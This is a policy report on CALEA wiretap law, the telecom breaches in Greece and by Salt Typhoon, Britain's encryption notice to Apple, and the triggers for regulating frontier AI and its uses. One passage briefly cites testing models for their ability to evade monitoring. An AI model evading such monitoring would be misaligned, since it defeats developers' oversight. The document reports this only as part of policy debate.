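CALEA exempts "information services", a term it defines in almost the same words as the telecommunications law that replaced the FCC's categories of basic and enhanced services. If the exemption stood alone, a suspect could escape the Act by moving from the telephone to the internet. Congress therefore added the "substantial replacement" clause, which lets the FCC treat a provider as a telecommunications carrier if three things are true:

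1. It provides switching or transmission of communications.
2. Its service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service".
3. Covering it is in the public interest.

The FCC had never used this clause when the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked it in March 2004 to extend the law to broadband and internet telephony. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) did so, addressing each of the three conditions in turn.

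Some companies argued that "switching" meant the telephone switches Congress knew in 1994, but the FCC decided that it also included internet routers, because otherwise the clause could never apply to a new technology. On the second condition, some wanted the FCC to wait until a new service was in widespread use, but the FCC asked whether the service replaced a significant function for an individual customer. In 1994, a household could use its telephone line to make calls and to dial an internet provider. Internet telephony replaced the first function and broadband replaced the second. The FCC also considered competition, new technology, and public safety and national security, and found that covering both services was in the public interest.

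This trigger is unusual because whether the law covers a service depends partly on what its customers would have used before. Lawmakers in 1994 could write it by knowing what a telephone line did, without having to predict broadband. But a service that does something no telephone line ever did is not a replacement for one, so this trigger does not cover it.

The resulting boundary runs through the middle of some services:

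| Service | Does CALEA cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary telephone call | Yes, since 1994 |
| Redirecting a voicemail message | Yes |
| Storing a voicemail message | No, it is an information service |
| Broadband connection | Yes, under the 2005 order |
| Internet telephone service that can call ordinary phones and receive calls from them | Yes, under the 2005 order |
| Storing email for a customer | No, it is an information service |
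| Call between two users of an app with no link to the telephone network | The 2005 order does not cover the app |

Newly covered companies had 18 months from 14 November 2005 to comply, which made the deadline 14 May 2007.

On 23 September 2005, the day it released this order, the FCC also released one classifying broadband over telephone lines as an information service under telecommunications law. The FCC treated the same line as an information service when deciding what rivals and customers were owed, and as partly telecommunications when deciding whether the police could tap it. The apparent inconsistency reflects the different purposes of the two laws. A regulator could reasonably want to leave broadband companies' business alone and still want them to carry out wiretaps.

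### The appeal

Universities and other groups challenged the order, and a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, accepted that broadband combined telecommunications with information services. Telecommunications law put the whole combination in one category, but CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services. The FCC could therefore apply CALEA to the transmission but not to services such as email storage and web hosting. Under Chevron deference, the FCC's reading only had to be reasonable.

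Judge Harry Edwards, who dissented, thought the FCC had rewritten the Act. CALEA defines an information service as one that offers information capabilities "via telecommunications", so transmission is part of every exempt service. Edwards argued that if the FCC could separate the transmission and regulate it, nothing would remain of the exemption. He called the FCC's explanation "utter gobbledygook". CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reports that Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also thought the ruling went against Congress's intent, because it applied a 1994 telephone law to the internet.

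Edwards had a strong argument about the wording, and the clause would still have had some effect under his reading. He would have let the FCC cover internet telephony, which serves the same function as a telephone and which the FCC had not classified as an information service. But broadband had also replaced telephone lines for internet access, and under his reading the police would have lost their guaranteed access to a household's internet traffic when the household gave up dial-up.

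The end of Chevron deference left earlier rulings like this one in place, but courts would not defer to the FCC in the same way if it now tried to extend CALEA to another kind of service. The agency might still fare better in court than it did with net neutrality, because the replacement clause expressly assigns the finding to the agency.

Since 2005, many conversations have moved to apps that encrypt them between the users' devices. If a suspect calls an accomplice on such an app over home broadband, the broadband company can send the police all the data that crosses the line, as CALEA requires, but the police can't understand the conversation. The Act does not require a carrier to decrypt a message unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key. The wiretap capability still works after every upgrade to the line, but it gives the police less when the app does the encryption.

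### Can intruders use the same access?

Security engineers have long objected that a system built to copy calls secretly for the police can copy them for anyone who gains control of it. The clearest case comes from Greece, where intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the operation. Vodafone Greece had not bought the system for managing lawful wiretaps, but its supplier, Ericsson, had included the underlying interception software in an upgrade to the network's switches. The intruders turned it on and used it without the company's knowledge.

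Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, is a less clear case. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine US telecommunications and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have had months of access to the systems carriers use to answer wiretap requests. The next month, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests. Such information could show a foreign spy agency which of its people the FBI was watching.

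The Salt Typhoon hackers don't appear to have needed the wiretap systems to get in. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the breaches to publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. A carrier with no wiretap system would have had the same flaws, and intruders could still have stolen its records of who called whom. The breaches therefore support a narrower objection than the Greek case does. Requiring wiretap systems puts something valuable to spies inside every network, and those systems are only as safe as the rest of the carrier's equipment.

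### A duty to secure the network

A report commissioned by CISA in June 2022 warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecommunications networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that early publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That is possible, since a rule requiring carriers to fix known flaws would have addressed the weaknesses the hackers exploited. The report's warning about SS7, an old system telephone networks use to communicate with each other, would have helped less. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for early reconnaissance but not to enter the networks.

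On 16 January 2025 the FCC interpreted section 105 of CALEA as a duty for carriers to secure their whole networks against unauthorised interception. The section requires a carrier to ensure that a wiretap "within its switching premises" can begin only with legal authorisation and the deliberate action of an employee. Under the FCC's interpretation, carriers would be unlikely to meet their duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting each employee's access. Failing to fix known flaws would also fall short.

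The FCC, under new leadership, voted two to one on 20 November 2025 to withdraw this ruling. It held that section 105 created a narrow duty about wiretaps on the carrier's switching premises, and that "interception" meant capturing communications in transit, not reading stored data. It also preferred cooperation, noting that carriers had agreed during 2025 to fix vulnerable equipment faster and share more information about threats. Three industry groups welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying that companies needed agility to respond to complex threats. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives companies have to fix the weaknesses that allowed it.

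The FCC's 2025 reading fits the words "switching premises" well. But in 2005 the agency refused to limit "switching" to 1994 equipment, because that would have stopped CALEA from keeping up with technology. The difference comes partly from Congress, which wrote a clause for extending the access duty to new services but no similar clause for extending the security duty to the rest of the network. The duty to give police access can therefore grow as technology changes, but the FCC now says the duty to keep others out can't.

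The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the reversal was a rule, which the FCC should have submitted to Congress before it took effect but did not. Congress could use the Congressional Review Act to overturn the reversal, but senators from both parties have proposed something milder. Their September 2026 bill would create voluntary best practices and voluntary independent certification for companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

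### British orders to individual companies

CALEA imposes the same public duties on every carrier it covers. British law lets the Home Secretary, the interior minister, give a "technical capability notice" to an individual company under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations, which can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A senior judge acting as an independent commissioner must approve it, and the company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. The authorities still need a separate warrant or other authorisation to read a customer's data.

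A company could respond by redesigning its service so that it no longer had anything to hand over. An amendment passed in 2024 therefore created "notification notices", which can require a company to give the Home Secretary reasonable notice before making specified changes that would reduce its ability to help. The government said this would give officials time to prepare and would not let them veto a product. But under the same amendment, a company that asks for a review of a capability notice cannot make such changes during the review unless the Home Secretary agrees. If officials learn of a new encryption feature before launch, they could issue a capability notice and, if the company asks for a review, hold the feature back at least until the review ends. Apple warned Parliament in January 2024 that the proposals could let Britain secretly veto security features for users worldwide.

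### Apple's encrypted backups

By default, Apple encrypts the backups and photos that customers store on iCloud but keeps the keys in its data centres. It can therefore unlock a suspect's backup when the authorities present a valid order. In 2022 it introduced an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys for most of this data only on the user's devices. Apple then can't read that data, even if the authorities present a warrant.

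In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice. Later that month Apple stopped letting new customers in Britain turn the setting on and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers.

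The American government objected because a notice affecting Apple's customers everywhere would have made Americans' data less secure too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, apparently limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

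The government argues that it is only asking Apple to keep doing what the company already did. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Apple had helped pursue criminals for several years and that the notice requires it to "maintain the ability to do so". In the government's view, a judge can authorise police to enter a home or open a parcel, and online data should be no different. The spokesperson added that such questions should be decided by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

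Apple says it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple questions in court whether the 2016 Act can regulate the security services a company offers at all, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires.

"Maintain" accurately describes the requirement for customers on the default setting, because Apple already holds their keys. It is less accurate for those who chose Advanced Data Protection, since Apple can't read most of their data and would have to regain access to it. The government could fairly answer that Apple has long held its default customers' keys and presumably considers that safe enough for them. But the customers most likely to choose the stronger setting include journalists, politicians and others whom spies target. In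 December 2024, after Salt Typhoon, CISA advised people at high risk of surveillance to use only messaging apps with end-to-end encryption.

Apple's response also limits what the notice can achieve. Police can reach the backup of a British suspect who would otherwise have turned the setting on, but a careful criminal can store an encrypted copy elsewhere. Everyone else in Britain loses the setting too. Officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they learned of such access. If they are right, police would gain more than this suggests, but nobody has published figures to test the claim.

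### A notice nobody would confirm

The city councils in earlier sections could debate a surveillance tool in public. In Britain, the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice. The most visible sign of one was that a setting had disappeared from people's phones. The government told the tribunal that confirming the notice would damage national security.

The tribunal disagreed on 19 November 2026 in an open judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Newspapers had reported the notice after briefings from unnamed officials, which the judges inferred the government had authorised. Official confirmation would therefore tell hostile groups little they didn't already know. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Secretary had also produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's earlier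 disclosures, in April 2025, had caused any harm. The judges accepted that publishing the full notice and all the evidence would damage national security, so much of the dispute remains secret.

They did not decide whether the notice is lawful. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty have brought their own challenge, and they, Apple and the government expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. In late November 2026 new customers in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, while customers elsewhere could. Existing British users still had it, because Apple had not yet set a date for them to turn it off.

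## What should switch on the rules for general-purpose AI models?

A law for general-purpose AI models has to pick out the few worth supervising from many thousands. The EU, California and New York do this mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That measure is becoming less reliable. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer operations to train than California's threshold. Lawmakers could instead rely on tests of what each model can do, let officials choose the models, or cover every company that spends enough on AI research. Company spending is probably the most durable trigger, but it misses small firms and people who modify downloaded models.

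### Europe's two tiers

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the developer of a model, whatever other companies later build with it. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, though most open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations in training as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

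The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which puts it in a stricter class. That threshold is a hundred times higher than the one for general-purpose models. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model doesn't belong in the stricter class. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

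*Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than those of any American state. However, the EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, while one American state now requires outside audits.

### Three American states

California's first attempt was a 2024 bill called SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold, and later amendments also required the computing to cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected that a fixed number would go out of date, since it could catch routine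 models while missing small, efficiently trained ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the compute threshold and dropped the shutdown requirement. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the same developer. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the law defines a catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

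*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. The law does not let the state approve or block a model, but the evidence the state gathers can inform later laws.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as amended. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An early version would have required them to hire outside evaluators, but the legislature removed that requirement after fierce opposition.

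Illinois went further on this point with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The act requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and to have an independent auditor check their safety practices every year. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described this audit as covering developers of frontier models.

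California may now go further than both states. In November 2026 a state report recommended independent testing throughout training and release, emergency power for the state to shut a model down, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law. In June, CSIS had written that the shutdown provision had lost support and that none of the newer state bills it examined had one.

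### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training begins. For the first and usually largest stage, called pretraining, engineers estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to correct the weights afterwards. A model with 300 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.7 × 10^25 operations. That puts it in Europe's stricter class but well below California's line.

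A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, so a law based on compute can impose duties before a dangerous model exists. A capability test can only be run once there is a model to test. Compute is also expensive, so most small companies fall below the threshold without needing an exemption. For several years, compute also tracked capability fairly well, because developers improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more text.

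Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 marks a point at which models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research has found catastrophic potential to be especially likely above 10^26. Supporters of SB 1047 chose 10^26 as a rough way to cover the generation of models after those of 2024.

### How the measure wears out

In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. It usually does better on hard questions when it has longer to think. A limit on training compute doesn't count the extra computing this takes, because it happens after training. Two customers can get quite different abilities from the same model if one lets it work for ten seconds and the other for an hour.

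Later stages of training also make compute a weaker measure of a model's ability. Developers used to spend about 99% of their training compute on pretraining. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, reinforcement learning and other later stages took perhaps 10 to 20% and contributed much more to ability than that share suggests. SB 53 counts the compute used in these stages, but that doesn't help much if some operations improve a model far more than others.

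Anthropic has published some evidence that models can become more capable without better pretraining. Its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison between companies is rough because they measured loss on different text, but the Sonnet results come from one company and support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index has risen almost twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, with the change coming around the time developers turned to reasoning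 and reinforcement learning.

Small models can also match large ones. OpenAI's o3-mini equalled the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out, though training it very probably took fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models together, each working on part of a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a group is any less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

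People can disagree even about how to count training compute. They might dispute whether to include work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or the compute a large model uses to write practice problems for a smaller one. If a model keeps learning after release, its total would grow every day. Regulators can settle all of these questions, but companies near the threshold would have reason to prefer answers that kept them under it, and two states might answer differently.

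Compute is still useful. A model trained with 10^21 operations is very unlikely to rival the leading ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better technical proxy. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models, and as methods improve, it misses a growing number of capable ones.

### Which Claude models cross the line?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret.

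Anthropic didn't list the models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed which ones fall on each side. The table applies those guesses to the two lines.

| Claude models | Guess at training compute | Europe (10^25) | California and New York (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Probably above 10^26 | Stricter class | Probably covered |
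| Opus 5.5 | Probably above 10^26 | Stricter class | Probably covered |
| Opus 5.0 | Possibly below 10^26 | Probably stricter class | Unclear |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably below 10^26 | Probably stricter class | Probably not covered |

A very capable model could fall between Europe's threshold and California's. Nesov had earlier estimated that training the first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. If the true figure is a quarter of that, it is 7.5 × 10^25, which is above Europe's threshold of 10^25 but below California's of 10^26.

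In California, Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because a company only has to have trained one model above the threshold. It would therefore still need to publish a framework, but it wouldn't have to publish a report on a new model below the threshold or tell the state about an incident involving one. A rival that kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable those models were.

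McCandlish gave the example of an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this to bring more Claude models under the rules and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

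David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. He warns that it would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, and he puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In October he similarly objected that a bill Anthropic had drafted would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post republished in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

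Sacks may be right about the largest models, but his figure doesn't fit the Claude models that advanced the state of the art with less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed line. His worry about start-ups is more serious, because a line low enough to cover efficient models today will cover ordinary ones in a few years. A revenue test like California's would address much of that worry, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

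### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A law could apply to models based on what they can do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, rather than use training compute as a proxy. On paper, the EU already does this, because its compute threshold only creates a presumption about what a model can do.

Used alone, though, a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to test their models. Suppose a law requires yearly audits of any model that passes a test of weapons knowledge. A company whose model passes must pay for the audits, while a company that never runs the test can truthfully say it knows of no such ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse, because the public depends heavily on developers to find out what their models can do. They add that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

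A regulator could require the tests, but it would need some other criterion for deciding who must run them, as well as access to the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its main conclusions freely in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Legal powers would give a regulator access to such evidence but would not settle how to interpret it.

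Some researchers hope for a measurement that is harder to dispute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. He also warned that a limit on loss alone might lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which can create its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model, including its ability to evade monitoring, with a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next one.

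### Letting officials choose the model

Officials can also pick out models one at a time, which the EU allows as a backstop. The Commission can put a model in the stricter class even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, after considering criteria such as its test results and number of business users. The developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

The United States took a looser approach in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was studying an order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models.

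On 12 June, however, the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

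In this case, officials used their discretion to control a whole platform. A company that used Fable to draft contracts lost access for up to 19 days, as did anyone who might have used it to break into a network. The advantage is that officials could act quickly on a particular model without waiting for a legislature to agree on a threshold, a power SB 53 does not give California.

The drawback is that a developer can't easily predict the next order, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. The British government was also silent about its notice to Apple, but the Investigatory Powers Act at least sets out who must approve such a notice and how a company can ask for a review.

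### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules based on a company's size. Their sample law covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only spending on models that train on large and varied data and are meant for a wide range of tasks, with reasoning comparable to a typical person's or better. A firm that makes only face recognition software would be outside the law, however much it spent. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they suggest that lawmakers might count only spending on compute instead.

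They compare banks with drug companies. Regulators can approve each drug because nothing the manufacturer does later will make a packet of tablets that has left the factory more dangerous. With banks, regulators supervise the company itself, because risks it takes elsewhere can make a savings account unsafe overnight. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they keep changing their models and run them on their own computers for millions of customers.

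Some of the risks also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model abroad. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Or a company might own a highly capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker one that has it, and the two together could do what neither could alone. A rule about models above some threshold could miss all of these risks, while a rule about the company can cover how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and combines its systems.

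Covering the company also removes its incentive to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, since it is covered whatever it finds. The law can require regular reports on new abilities in any of the company's models, which avoids much of the argument over when a modified model counts as new. Anthropic's disclosure has made the proposal more attractive than it was in 2025. A company with a budget of billions would be covered whether its best model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train.

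The choice of trigger does little to determine what the rules require. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from publishing safety tests to constant inspections like those at a nuclear power plant, without favoring any. SB 53 already partly regulates companies, because it takes revenue into account and requires a framework for managing the developer's risks, but it covers only companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

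One objection to a spending threshold is that companies would evade it by splitting their research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to be easier in AI, because only five to ten American firms build the most advanced models and an odd reorganisation would be obvious.

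The harder objection is that companies that spend less might also build dangerous models. The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. The efficiency gains that let Anthropic train leading models with less compute should eventually let a start-up train them with less money. By Nesov's figures, if Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods discovered since then make training about three times as efficient, an equally good model would now take about 10^26.

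Open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, widen the gap. Someone might spend a few thousand dollars retraining one to be a better attacker, far below a $1 billion threshold. A compute threshold would probably miss that person too, because a short round of retraining takes few operations. A company rule could at least make a large developer assess this risk before publishing the weights, if the developer was within the government's reach.

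Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the spread of dangerous abilities beyond the largest companies. They think strict rules on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, and they would put money into making critical infrastructure harder to attack. California's November report instead recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for every AI company. Those standards would cover the start-up, but they would also bring back the burden on small firms that the spending threshold was meant to avoid.

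## Can AI be regulated by what it is used for instead?

Governments can regulate many of AI's risks by regulating how it is used. Under use-based rules, the same model can be subject to strict rules in a clinic and none in a video game. This suits harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring or a bad prescription, but not harms that occur before anyone uses the model. There is still little practical evidence, because the EU and Colorado have both postponed their broad use-based laws. Utah has tested a much narrower version in medicine.

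### One model, many risks

A company can use one general-purpose model to write children's stories, draft contracts, fix code and sort job applications. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that each use brings its own risk. The stories might contain unsuitable material, the contracts might include invented facts, the code might have security holes, and the sorting might discriminate. A regulator can't tell which of these risks to worry about from the amount of computing used to train the model, because the model is the same in all four cases.

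Wang and colleagues therefore call rules based on training compute or model size "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Companies can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. After the EU placed special rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. A rule about a crop's effects on health would have covered both methods.

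The setting can also determine whether a system works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A regulator concerned with one use can check for such failures, for example by having doctors review the same prescription refill requests as an AI system and counting how often they disagree. No similar check exists for everything a general-purpose model might do.

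Many risky uses of AI already have a regulator. Medical boards know what a safe prescription looks like, and courts have spent decades deciding when one work copies another. Wang and colleagues worry that a single AI law would sideline these experts.

They apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license researchers. These controls work whichever model the attacker used, including one downloaded from abroad. Regulators would still have to check whether AI was weakening the controls, for instance by suggesting ingredients nobody screens.

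Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences beyond making models safer and restricting access to them. If they are right, rules for a handful of developers will leave much of the risk in place, which strengthens the case for rules in hospitals, banks and schools. But they also criticise people who defend existing professions for their own sake, such as by banning AI legal advice. A regulator who knows a profession well may also want to protect it from competition.

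### Europe's list and Colorado's law

The EU's AI Act has a list of high-risk uses, separate from its compute threshold for general-purpose models and its ban on live face recognition by police. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising faces in recorded footage
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- education, such as marking exams
- employment, such as filtering job applications
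- essential services, such as credit scoring and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Within each area the Act names particular uses, so a chatbot that tells employees how to book holidays would normally fall outside the listed uses. A company that sells a system for a listed use must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The Act exempts some systems that do only a minor task, such as sorting documents, unless they profile people.

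Under these rules, an upgrade matters mainly if it changes the system's purpose. The maker of a general chatbot could add ten languages to it without making it high-risk. If another company then used the chatbot to rank job applicants, that change of purpose would give the company the legal duties of a provider.

These duties were meant to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as toys and lifts.

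Colorado passed a similar law in 2024. It covered AI that played a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The companies using the systems would also have had to write impact assessments. The legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps make such a decision. Someone who is turned down will be able to get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the result. The new law drops the impact assessments and the broad duty to prevent discrimination.

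In early December 2026, companies did not yet have to follow the EU's high-risk rules or Colorado's law, while the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. One likely reason for the difference is that few companies train general-purpose models, but a rule about hiring software affects every employer that uses it, and each field needs its own standards.

### Utah's medical pilots

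Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy starts with a single product and a single task. It can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one company, for up to 12 months at first, to find out whether the rule should change. The agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

One pilot lets Doctronic's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In October 2026, Utah let a second company, Nolla Health, use AI to start acne treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month. Nolla's AI treats only adults with milder acne and must choose from a short list of topical treatments.

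Oversight of Nolla loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

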